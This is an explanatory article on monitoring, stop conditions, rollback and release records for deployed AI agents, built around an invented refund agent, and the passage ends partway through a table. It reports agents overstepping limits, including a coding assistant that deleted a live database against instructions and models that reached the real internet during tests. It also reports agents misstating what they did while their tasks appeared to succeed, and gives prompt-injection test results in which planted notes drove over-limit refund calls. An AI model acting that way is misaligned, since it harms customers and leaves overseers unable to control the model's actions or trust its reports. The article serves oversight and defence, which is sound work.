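# Rollback, stop conditions and monitoring plans for AI agents after release

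## Why does an AI agent need a plan for after its release?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions through tools. It can send messages, change files or move money, whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to read. After receiving a request, the model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next action, and it may repeat these steps dozens of times before the task ends. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents that already serve customers of Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, on matters such as card delivery, credit limits and debt.

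A release decision is a decision by a named person or body to let an agent operate, with or without limits. Most releases are scoped deployments, in which the agent is limited to stated tasks, actions, users, amount of use and time period. An approval record lists these limits.

An organisation releases a configured system, which includes the model and its prompts, tools, permissions, memory, data and safeguards, as actually run. The whole configuration matters because the same model can draft emails in one company and pay invoices in another. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary. It treats an agent with read-only access in a closed test environment as a different risk from the same product with access to live systems, and its description of a deployment includes the accountable owner and the time at which the configuration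 was in force. At Nubank, the instructions, procedures, reply templates, tool descriptions and working memory each have their own versions, so a new agent can be created without changing the model.

A plan for the time after release has four parts. Monitoring gathers evidence about what the agent does in use and brings it to someone who can act. Stopping means pausing, restricting or withdrawing the agent when a stop condition occurs, which is an observation that the organisation decided in advance would require this. Rolling back returns the configured system to an earlier version or state, and effects in the world that cannot be undone have to be offset by a compensating action, such as recovering a wrongly paid refund. Renewal and retesting keep the approval current. The approval expires on a set date unless someone renews it, and some changes require the organisation to repeat earlier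 tests before relying on their results again. An organisation can easily have one of these parts without the others. For example, an alarm does not stop the agent if nobody on duty has the authority to switch it off, and switching it off does not recover money it has already paid out.

### What tests before release cannot settle

Tests before release are useful. Gupta and colleagues found a strong correlation between an agent's scores in simulated conversations and its results with real customers. But those results were averages (customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved without a human), which a test of moderate size measures well. Even on these measures, the live trial unexpectedly showed that the agent that explains products solved slightly fewer problems without a human than its predecessor, because requests to the model intermittently failed.

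The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and performance in the world. The tester chooses the tasks, often simulates the users and keeps the tools fixed, so a test covers only a sample of real use, and for agents that sample is small. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions in advance, because developers build agents to choose their own steps, and thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs more than most deployers can afford. Programmers can measure what share of a conventional program's code their tests exercise, but Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find no accepted counterpart for agents. They also report that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects address matters such as security, speed or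 resilience.

Repeating a test can also change its result. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of the same computer tasks by an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times. For about four in ten tasks, a single trial could therefore have passed or failed.

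Part of the variation comes from sampling. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and a random draw based on them picks the piece. When the same researchers made three smaller models always take the most likely piece instead, two became more reliable and one became less reliable. For all three, the share of tasks solved three times out of three was still lower than the single-run success rate (18% against 26% for one of them). Cosmetic changes to the environment also lowered the share of tasks that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved three times out of three, from 61% to 56%.

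Better models have closed this gap only slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. They scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Overall reliability, which includes consistency, improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains in simulated customer service and barely visible gains on open-ended assistant tasks. Stronger models have appeared since, and the percentages may not apply to them. Repeated tests are still needed because a release decision depends on how often an agent succeeds at a task, and one successful run shows only that it can.

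Some failures are too rare to show up in any practical number of test runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) argues that a released model often answers orders of magnitude more queries than its test set contained, so a behaviour with a tiny probability per query can be absent from the test but almost certain to occur in use. Replaying real traffic does not remove the problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the new model continues conversations sampled from past use. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a one in ten chance of including it. The sampled conversations also come from people using an older model, who may ask different things of a more capable one.

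All of this assumes that the system in use stays the same as the one tested. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) treats live traffic as the final benchmark, because no recorded workload fully matches it and a version that passed on yesterday's workload may fail on today's. Hsu and colleagues add that the system itself changes as the model is updated, tools are added and credentials change. They warn that a deployment can drift outside its limits in this way without anyone in the institution having decided that it should. An organisation can slow this drift by freezing its own prompts and tools, but it cannot stop its customers' requests from changing, and it may not control the model if it rents it from a supplier.

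### What separates an agent from ordinary software

Software teams have long handled unexpected problems after release by restoring the old version. This fixes less when the software is an AI agent. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that restoring a configuration does not reverse irreversible actions outside it. For example, it does not undo emails the agent has sent or payments it has made. Conventional software also sends emails and makes payments, but a programmer has written down the conditions under which it does so, and a reader of the code can find them, whereas an agent's model selects actions case by case.

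Gupta and colleagues note that a single wrong action at a bank can cause a large loss. They also insist that every tool that changes something should be idempotent, meaning that a second identical call has no further effect. Otherwise, a model that repeats a call because the first result was unclear might send two replacement cards to a customer who asked for one.

One instruction can set off a long series of actions. Huo and colleagues call the record of such a series a trajectory, which includes the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. In their example, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have built on it. By then, each step may have taken effect. A conventional program often halts with an error message where it fails, but an agent can carry on and finish with a wrong or unsafe result and no error message. Explicit prohibitions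 do not always prevent harm. Among the incidents that Rabanser and colleagues cite is a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

An agent can also get the right result by breaking the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined three models on τ-bench, a widely used test in which agents change airline bookings and handle shop orders and refunds for simulated customers. The test scores the outcome, but Cao and colleagues also checked whether the agent's actions followed the company's policy, whether it described that policy correctly, and whether it had done what it told the customer it had done. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes, depending on the setting, involved at least one violation, and a monitor that checks only outcomes would miss all of them. These percentages count misstatements and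 ignored preferences as well as forbidden actions. They also rely on grading by a language model and on a test in which the researchers found faults.

On the same test, with the known faulty airline tasks removed, Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, although the newest models committed markedly fewer violations overall. They think the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable where its output is the final action.

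### Staged release, and where it fits agents badly

Software engineers accept that some defects escape testing, so they often release a new version in stages. It goes first to a small share of users or tasks and spreads only if the results are acceptable. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the procedure. Engineers send perhaps 5% of traffic to the new version (the canary) and leave the rest on the old one (the control). Software compares the two on a few measures, such as the share of failed requests and response time. If the canary does clearly worse, all traffic goes back to the old version, or a person gets an alert. If 20% of requests to the canary fail, those failures affect 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, of all requests, compared with 20% if the new version had gone to everybody at once.

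Agents can benefit from gradual rollout. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic ran old and new versions of its research agent side by side and moved traffic over gradually, so that an update would not break agents in the middle of a task. But gradual rollout was developed for web services, and several of its assumptions fail for agents.

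The comparison works only if a machine can count the failures. A web server returns an error code when a request fails, but a payment tool that sends a refund to the wrong customer returns a success code, so the error rate that engineers see does not rise. The basic method also suits requests that finish within seconds. For slower work, Google advises running the trial for at least as long as one unit of work takes, and a payment is arguably not finished until the customer has read the bank statement.

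An agent's behaviour is also less repeatable. The release principles in the same chapter begin with builds that always produce the same output from the same inputs. An agent's files can meet that standard while its behaviour varies from run to run, so part of any difference between canary and control is chance, and it takes more cases to detect a defect. The two groups may also interfere with each other. They often share databases even in ordinary services, and an agent that writes to shared customer records changes what the other version reads next.

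The most important assumption behind the 1% in the example is that failures are small and interchangeable. That is reasonable when a failure means somebody has to reload a page. Google leaves data leaks out of the calculation, and warns that artificial test traffic on a billing system could charge real customers. For an agent with access to money, a trial on 5% of customers limits the number of wrong payments but not their size.

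Lonkar therefore distinguishes agents by what they can do. Splitting traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. For one that changes records, Lonkar suggests shadow mode, in which the agent works on real requests without its actions taking effect, or a mode in which a person approves actions first. Limits on tools, data and the number of calls can narrow a trial further. Lonkar proposes this design but has not tried it on a working agent. Shadow mode also can't show how customers would have responded, because the agent's actions never reach them.

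Once a staged release ends and the new version serves everybody, there is no control group left to compare it with, but the users, data and tools keep changing. From then on, the organisation depends on its plan. The plan has to specify what people or programs monitor, how quickly a warning reaches someone, and who has the authority to act on it. It also has to specify what to stop (one tool, one kind of task or the whole agent), which earlier state to restore, and who repairs the effects that remain. Finally, it has to set how long the approval lasts before somebody must decide again.

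## What should a limited release decision put in writing?

The approval record needs release conditions, which are precise statements that must remain true for the approval to hold. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to monitor, because people could disagree about which observations would prove it false. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that people can check a claim about an agent only if they settle four things before looking at any evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would decide it (and who writes them), and the rule for reaching a verdict.

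In Zhao's invented example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao rewrites this to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a named policy. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve the specific recipient and file before the email is sent. The new claim leaves out emails without attachments, but it is clear what would refute it. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the log of the separate server that issues permissions contains no permission. If the server's log is complete, this email refutes the claim.

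Confirming the claim is harder. If the agent's log omitted an unapproved email, it would look the same as if nobody had sent the email, and a digital signature on the log would not reveal the omission. Zhao therefore wants a second record that the agent does not write, such as the mail gateway's log. For refunds, this could be the payment provider's ledger. Approvals need similar care. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) treats a signed approval as evidence that an approval was recorded, which does not establish that anyone authorised the action. Zhao has not tested the method on real records.

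MLCommons (2025), a non-profit consortium that builds benchmarks, asked its community what evaluations a decision maker would need before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. Its financial services group later told an international standard setter that "agents need to be scoped to be measured" (*Response to the FSB Consultation Report*, 2026). Two proposals from autumn 2026 turn this idea into a written form. The Agent Reliability Profile mainly describes an agent's limits and the evidence that they hold, while R-BED adds rules for deciding whether to release it.

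### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose the Profile for banks and other financial firms, in a working draft that they circulated for comment in September 2026. Each Profile covers one deployed agent and makes one claim, that the agent works reliably within stated limits. They write the limits as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

where *D* is the deployment, *T* the agent's level of autonomy, *O* the domain in which it operates, *A*⁺ the kinds of action it may take, *A*⁻ the kinds it may not take, and *C* the controls around it.

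Autonomy has five tiers:

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over when it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, while a person does the task | Not applicable |
| T1 | Carries out single actions, each at a person's request | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handover |
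| T4 | Acts within its limits with no approval at the time | The system, by entering a tested safe state |

An agent whose limits nobody has specified gets status U (unprofiled), which calls for repair, suspension or a documented decision to accept a high risk.

The tier depends on what people do as well as on the settings. If the software requires approval for every action but the logs show staff accepting everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as T3. They look at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest inserting harmless but wrong proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. The system blocks these proposals before they take effect. The Financial Stability Board's final guidance of October 2026 calls for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers in advance for when an agent must ask a person, according to CNA's *Global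 financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

The operating domain covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. It determines what a realistic test looks like. The agent should also recognise when a request falls outside the domain and halt, refuse or pass the request on, and testers can check whether it does.

The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard their effects are to reverse, from reading data to creating further agents. It counts placing a hold on a card as partially reversible and moving funds as irreversible. A refund seems to belong with moving funds, although a company can sometimes recover one. The action claim fails if the agent's credentials allow any class outside the permitted set, even if the agent has never taken an action in that class. An auditor can therefore find the fault before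 the agent does any damage.

Controls include spending caps, approval steps, restricted credentials and separation from live systems. The claim fails if a control is in the documentation but not in the running configuration. Hsu and colleagues want people to consider all these elements together, because autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. The actions of a fully autonomous agent that can only read are less risky than those of an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, although access to sensitive data can make the read-only agent riskier overall.

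The issued Profile adds four things to the scope:

*P*(*D*) = {*S*(*D*), *E*, *F*, *V*, *I*}

*E* is the evidence, with a note of where each item came from. *F* is a set of minimum requirements, or floors, that the agent either passes or fails. *V* sets how long the claim holds and what would void it earlier, and *I* identifies the issuer, the deployment and the method, with signatures. The floors stop a good average from hiding a serious failure. For example, an agent that reviews financial-crime alerts must never invent a fact in a draft report. For the same reason, the Profile has no overall score. It reports measures such as consistency and rule compliance separately, drawing on the work of Rabanser and colleagues.

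Evidence comes in three levels. At Level 1, the institution compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings without running anything. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, a qualified outside assessor runs the tests. The institution can reach different levels for autonomy, domain, actions and controls, but the overall level is the lowest of the four. If its claim about autonomy is untested, the overall level is Level 1, however thoroughly it has tested the controls.

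### Why the claim covers the deployment

An imaginary bank's payments agent shows why Hsu and colleagues attach the claim to a deployment rather than a model. The supplier has shown that its product reconciles payments reliably. But the bank does not want an agent to move money by itself, so its Profile sets tier T2, allows the agent to read, analyse, draft and make internal notes, and forbids it to move funds or contact customers. The supplier's tests cannot establish whether the bank has withheld the ability to move funds, because that depends on credentials the bank issues. The bank can include those tests in its file as evidence, but it still has to make its own claim.

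Suppliers also publish little about their agents, though many document the underlying language models. *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency*, in Biometric Update, reports that researchers at Cambridge and other universities indexed 30 agents and found that only four had formal safety and evaluation documents specific to the agent.

The Profile records the controls an institution has chosen and tests whether they are real, but the institution and its regulators still choose the controls, so a bank could have an accurate Profile of an agent it should not release.

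### R-BED's rules for the decision

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, addresses the limited release decision. It is useful here mainly because it makes every step from a test result to a release decision explicit. Srivastava, an independent researcher, proposed it in November 2026, and nobody has validated it. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about its usefulness but has tested none of them.

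R-BED keeps the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision in separate records, so that a passed test does not turn into an approval by itself. An assessor gives each material claim one of four statuses:

- **Supported (bounded):** the evidence is adequate, but only for the versions, users, period and conditions tested.
- **Refuted:** the evidence shows a violation of a required condition or control.
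- **Unresolved:** the evidence is too thin, too narrow or not independent enough to decide.
- **Not applicable:** a written justification explains why the claim does not matter for this system.

Some claims are about a rate, such as how often a safeguard fails. For these, the organisation sets the highest acceptable rate before the test. The claim counts as supported only if the upper confidence bound, roughly the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, is no higher than that limit. Other claims allow no exceptions, so a single violation refutes them.

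The decision-maker has five options. *Deploy* lets the agent operate within its stated boundary. *Restrict* allows operation under tighter conditions while evidence is incomplete. *Escalate* passes the decision to a higher authority, with no new operation in the meantime. *Remediate* means fixing a fault and having someone independent retest the system before extending its use. *Stop* withdraws the system or one of its capabilities, temporarily or permanently.

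Eight rules govern the options that let an agent run. Every Deploy or Restrict decision needs a named authoriser, a date and an expiry date, and an expired authorisation is treated as no authorisation. The record must also state what would invalidate the approval and how the organisation would notice. An organisation cannot choose Deploy if a material claim is refuted, a categorical prohibition is unresolved, or an unresolved claim concerns a high-consequence (severe or irreversible) harm. Srivastava grades the harm as if no controls existed, so an organisation cannot avoid the stricter rules by citing a safeguard.

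A Restrict decision must state its scope, exposure limit, duration and population. If a refuted or unresolved claim concerns a high-consequence harm, the decision must also name a tested control, outside the model, that prevents this harm from reaching people. Nobody may rely on a control without evidence that it works. If a system could cause high-consequence harm, some of the evidence must come from people who did not build it, and the person who approves the release must not be its evaluator or business owner. The decision must also give an upper bound on the remaining risk or state that nobody could estimate it. Each exception needs a reason, an approver and an expiry date, and does not change the status of any claim.

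### The refund agent

Srivastava applies the rules to an invented customer-support agent. The agent answers questions about company policy, reads the account of the customer who has logged in, and can start a refund up to a set limit after an authenticated approval. It must not issue larger refunds, open other customers' accounts, or call a tool when the instruction to do so was hidden in a retrieved document. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model may follow planted text as if its user or operator had written it.

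The record contains four claims, and all the numbers are made up:

| Claim | Requirement | First tests | Retest with the added check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved note cannot override the refund policy | No violation | 3 of 20 notes caused an over-limit refund call | Notes still caused such calls | Refuted |
| The server rejects over-limit refunds whatever the model writes | Upper bound at most 0.10 | 0 of 25 completed, upper bound 0.137 | 0 of 60 completed, upper bound 0.060 | Supported |
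| No unauthorised refund is completed | No violation | No realistic outcome data | No realistic outcome data | Unresolved |
| Only the logged-in customer can obtain account data | Upper bound at most 0.10 | None reported | 0 of 60 disclosures, upper bound 0.060 | Supported |

In the first tests, 3 of 20 planted notes led the model to request a refund above the limit. The model can write a plausible reply to the customer while doing this, so a test that graded only replies could miss the problem. A single such request is enough to disprove the claim that the agent never requests a refund above the limit, so the agent fails this test.

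To find out what would happen after such a request, the testers then forced 25 over-limit calls through a test version of the payment gateway. None completed, but 25 attempts were too few to show that the failure rate was within the 10% limit the organisation had set beforehand. A true rate of up to 13.7% would still be compatible with the result. Nobody had tested how quickly staff would detect a completed refund either. The claim therefore remained unresolved, and the decision was to restrict the agent to a sandbox, a closed test environment.

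Next, the team added an independent authorisation service on the server, where the model cannot influence it. A reviewer from outside the build team repeated the tests. The model had not improved, as the planted notes still led it to make over-limit calls. However, none of 60 forced attempts completed, and the upper bound fell to 0.060, below the threshold. Staff intervened within the agreed time in all ten monitoring drills, although the example has no threshold for this measure.

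The agent still does not qualify for Deploy. Srivastava's reason is that the ban on unauthorised refunds is categorical and nobody has realistic evidence about it. The refuted claim about planted notes also seems to block Deploy, since the rules forbid it while any material claim is refuted. The decision is therefore another Restrict, this time a pilot on 5% of tickets for 30 days, in which people continue to approve refunds. The approval becomes void if an over-limit refund is completed, a drill fails, or there is a new version of the model, a tool or the authorisation service.

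The threshold of 0.10 is lenient for a safeguard on payments. Srivastava chose it for a small pilot with human approval and notes that a general release would need a far lower one. The record also gives no number for one risk, the harm that the refund policy itself might do to customers when the agent applies it correctly.

### What a 5% limit does not prevent

The traffic limit reduces the number of customers who use the agent, but it doesn't fix the cause of the agent's failures. A planted note in a ticket that reaches the agent is as likely to trigger an over-limit call as it would be in a full release.

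Sending the agent only a small share of tickets reduces the number of accidental errors, as in any staged release, but an attacker can get around this limit by trying repeatedly. Suppose each ticket is assigned at random, with a 5% chance of going to the agent. Someone who files *n* tickets then reaches the agent at least once with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 51% for 14 tickets and 95% for 60. Assigning customers instead of tickets would make the attack harder, because the attacker would need many accounts.

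Under R-BED, a percentage of traffic therefore does not count as a restriction on the cause of harm. In the example, the authorisation service blocks over-limit refunds, and a separate server control restricts every account query to the logged-in customer. These controls work even when the model has followed the planted note, and they would still be needed if the release covered only 1% of traffic.

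But each control covers only one route to harm. A planted note could also ask for an undeserved refund below the limit. The reported tests counted only refunds over the limit, so the pilot depends heavily on the people who approve the smaller ones. Srivastava elsewhere gives credit for human review only if reviewers catch errors inserted on purpose at a realistic workload, but the example reports no such test. A limit on refunds per day caps the loss but doesn't prevent it.

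R-BED strictly requires a tested, preventive control only for severe or irreversible harms. In the example, only the disclosure of another customer's data counts as high-consequence, but Srivastava also applies the requirement to unauthorised refunds, which count as moderate and partly reversible. A less careful organisation could avoid the requirement by grading a harm as moderate.

### Does the record become paperwork?

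A critic could say that all this produces documents and not safety. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod is a well-known precedent. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, a written argument that it was safe enough to fly. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

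The safety case for the RAF Nimrod missed the key dangers. The Haddon-Cave Review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which turned the work into a "tick-box" exercise. It also concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. One accident cannot show how often such documents fail, but this one shows that time, money and a formal method are not enough. The extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* adds that the project also had an independent adviser.

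Srivastava concedes that, under R-BED, a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. If the refund agent's testers had written 20 clumsy notes that no model would follow, they would not have refuted the claim about planted notes. The bound of 0.060 assumes that the 60 attempts are independent and resemble real use, but 60 nearly identical calls to a server that applies a fixed rule are closer to one repeated test. The list of harms also includes only those that the team and the people affected could think of.

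Incentives make this worse, because institutions and suppliers both gain from a favourable classification, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. Entries are hardest to distort when somebody can compare them with the running system. If the policy allows read-only access and the credential can write, the record is wrong. The same applies if the record lists an approval step that staff click through in two seconds. Judgements about which harms are severe, or whether a test was realistic, can't be checked this way, so they depend on a reviewer who is willing to disagree.

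Both proposals include a way to judge whether the effort is worthwhile. Hsu and colleagues would count Level 2 testing as a success if it surprises the institutions, for example by uncovering documented controls that nobody had configured. They would abandon the earlier step of compiling Profiles if it proved expensive or did not help anyone decide. One of Srivastava's untested hypotheses is that teams can complete a record at acceptable cost and that doing so changes at least one decision or safeguard. An organisation can apply the same standard to its own approvals. Its records are probably just paperwork if they have never delayed a release, narrowed an agent's permissions or led to a new control.

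## What should be monitored, and how does each signal relate to the release decision?

An approval record describes an agent at the time of signing. To check whether that description is still true later, the organisation needs a monitoring plan with an entry for each release condition. Each entry states the claim, the signal that would show it to be false, its source, how often to check the signal, the threshold, the owner, the required response and the permitted detection delay. Detection delay is the time between a failure and when someone able to act learns of it.

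### From a release condition to a monitored item

In Srivastava's example, one condition for the refund agent is that no completed refund it starts exceeds a set limit, such as £50.

The signal must differ depending on whether the claim is true. Here it is the amount of each completed refund. The number of over-limit refunds the agent requests is a signal for a different claim, about planted instructions. It doesn't show whether this claim is true, because the authorisation service can reject those requests.

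The source should be the payment provider's ledger, which serves as Zhao's second record because the agent cannot edit it.

The permitted detection delay depends on how much damage the company can accept, and this delay determines how often to check. Suppose the payment provider caps the agent's refunds at £400 an hour, and the company can accept a loss of £1,600. The company must then halt the agent completely within four hours of the first wrong refund. If stopping the agent takes half an hour, the permitted detection delay is three and a half hours. If an alert can take another half hour to reach the duty manager, the ledger check must run at least every three hours.

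The threshold is a single refund, because the claim allows no exceptions. A claim about a rate needs a threshold that allows for chance variation, since one set too low produces false alarms. The owner is a role staffed whenever the agent runs, with the authority to disable the refund tool. The plan also states the response in advance. "Investigate" is not enough on its own, because the agent keeps paying refunds meanwhile.

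The table applies the same steps to four conditions for the refund agent, with invented numbers.

| Release condition | Signal and source | How often | Threshold | Owner and required response | Permitted delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund above £50 is completed | Amounts in the payment provider's ledger | Every 3 hours | One refund | Payments duty manager disables the refund tool, and the approval lapses | 3.5 hours |
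| Only the logged-in customer obtains account data | Account number in each query, compared with the login session in the server's log | Every query | One disclosure | Security duty officer stops the agent | 15 minutes |
| Staff examine each refund before approving it | Wrong proposals, inserted on purpose, that staff approve, from the approval log | 20 proposals a week | Two approvals | Head of customer service suspends the agent's refunds | 8 days |
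| Refunds below the limit follow company policy | 100 closed tickets that staff grade afresh | Weekly | Four wrong decisions | Refund policy manager restricts the agent to drafting replies | 10 days |

The delays differ because some harms are harder to reverse than others. The company can often recover a £30 refund that broke its policy, so it can wait for the weekly sample to find such errors. But it cannot take back another customer's address once the agent has disclosed it.

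### Signals without a claim, and claims without a signal

Monitoring software usually displays many numbers that aren't tied to any release condition, such as response times, tool calls per ticket and conversation length. Suppose the refund agent's average conversation grows from six messages to nine. Customers may be bringing harder problems, the agent may be misunderstanding them, or a new reply template may ask one more question. If nobody decided beforehand how long conversations could get before the approval no longer held, people can use the increase to justify keeping the agent as easily as pausing it, and those who want to keep it will probably prefer the harmless explanation.

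Such numbers still help engineers find the cause of a fault, and sometimes reveal a condition nobody had considered. Once someone writes down that condition with a threshold and a response, the signal can count for or against the approval.

A claim without a signal is more dangerous, because a lack of alerts is easy to mistake for evidence that nothing went wrong. A week without alerts is stronger evidence of that when the monitor is more likely to catch a failure. Suppose a monitor checks 60% of refunds and flags 90% of the wrong ones among them. It catches 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all wrong refunds, so a single wrong refund has a 46% chance of going unnoticed. If the company thought there was a 20% chance that one had occurred this week, and the monitor never raises false alarms, a week without alerts lowers that estimate to about 10%. If no monitor covers refunds, there will be no alert either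 way, and the estimate stays at 20%.

A search of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, can miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August 2026 while preparing material for an outside evaluator.

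Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the first search, because Anthropic states what the wider search covered and that search found the known cases again. But about 98% of the transcripts received only the first scan, so the result depends on how well that scan recognised internet access.

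### Where the evidence comes from

A check before an action can prevent harm as well as detect it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For the refund agent, the authorisation service blocks the action. However, this kind of check has to run quickly and often evaluates only one proposed action. It would pass a normal-looking £40 refund even if it were the same customer's fifth that week.

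A human or automated reviewer can find such patterns by reading all of the agent's steps, from the request to the result. The reviewer can then see, for example, that the agent tried a second route after a system blocked the first. But this review happens after the agent has acted, often hours or days later, so it can only limit further harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore treats after-the-fact monitoring separately from blocking measures.

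Outcome data show what happened, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. For refunds, they include the ledger, disputed card payments and repeat customer contacts about the same problem. These data arrive late and can be hard to trace to a cause. They may also miss customers who give up after being wrongly refused.

User reports can uncover problems that nobody thought to look for. But people report problems they notice and are bothered by, and a customer who gets a £40 refund they weren't owed has little reason to complain. A company that relied on complaints would learn far more about wrongly refused refunds than about wrongly paid ones.

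The monitors also need periodic tests, because a lack of alerts can mean either that the agent is behaving well or that the monitor is broken. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that a gap in a safeguard against help with chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web appears to describe the same gap in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A daily test message that the filter should block, sent by the route the contractors used, would probably have exposed the gap within a day.

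For the refund agent, a tester could add a fictitious £60 refund to a copy of the ledger and measure how long the duty manager takes to respond. This tests the whole route from the signal to the person, so the test fails if the alert goes to the mailbox of someone who has left the company, even if the software worked. Such tests cover only the failures the tester thought of, so they give little assurance about new ones.

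### Do human reviewers really review?

Many limited releases depend on a person who approves each important action. Hsu and colleagues look at approval times and rejection rates for signs that this person is actually reviewing the actions. The approval log therefore has to record both, along with which documents the reviewer opened. If a case takes forty seconds to read and the median approval takes four, at least half of the approvals are too fast for the reviewer to have read the case. A long approval time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did read it, since they may have been on the phone.

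Rejection rates are ambiguous. If staff reject 2 of 1,000 proposals, the agent may be very good or the staff may be inattentive. Hsu and colleagues suggest inserting errors, which can separate the two explanations because the organisation knows that staff should reject them. For example, it could add a refund for an already refunded order to the normal queue while staff have their normal workload.

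Suppose staff catch 12 of 20 inserted errors, or 60%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, their two rejections suggest that about three of the 1,000 real proposals were wrong (2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 3.3) and that roughly one got through. If they catch only 1 of 20, the same two rejections suggest about 40 wrong proposals, of which 38 got through. These estimates are rough because the numbers are small, and they assume that staff reject only wrong proposals and that the inserted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

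The second assumption is the weaker one. Testers tend to write errors they would recognise themselves, and reviewers may learn to spot test cases by an odd customer name or by when they appear. A good score can therefore overstate the protection, though a bad score is still strong evidence that reviewers miss errors. Even a perfect score on 20 errors is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 17%, by the same method that gave an upper bound of 6% for 60 attempts in Srivastava's example.

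When reviewers fail the test, the agent moves to a higher autonomy tier under the Agent Reliability Profile, but the organisation can also try to fix the review process. Reprimanding the reviewers is unlikely to help if they have 600 proposals to review in a shift. Shortening the queue or sending them only unusual cases might help, and the organisation can repeat the test to find out.

### What practitioners told NIST

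The most systematic survey of monitoring so far is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on a literature review and three workshops. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held the workshops in April and May 2025, with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. For the literature review, the researchers started with 23 papers and followed citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop quotations by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

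This work produced six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply them to the refund agent.

| Category | What it measures | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Share of refund decisions that follow company policy |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Failed requests to the model |
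| Human factors | Quality and transparency of the system's interaction with people | Share of inserted errors that reviewers catch |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Planted notes that lead to over-limit requests |
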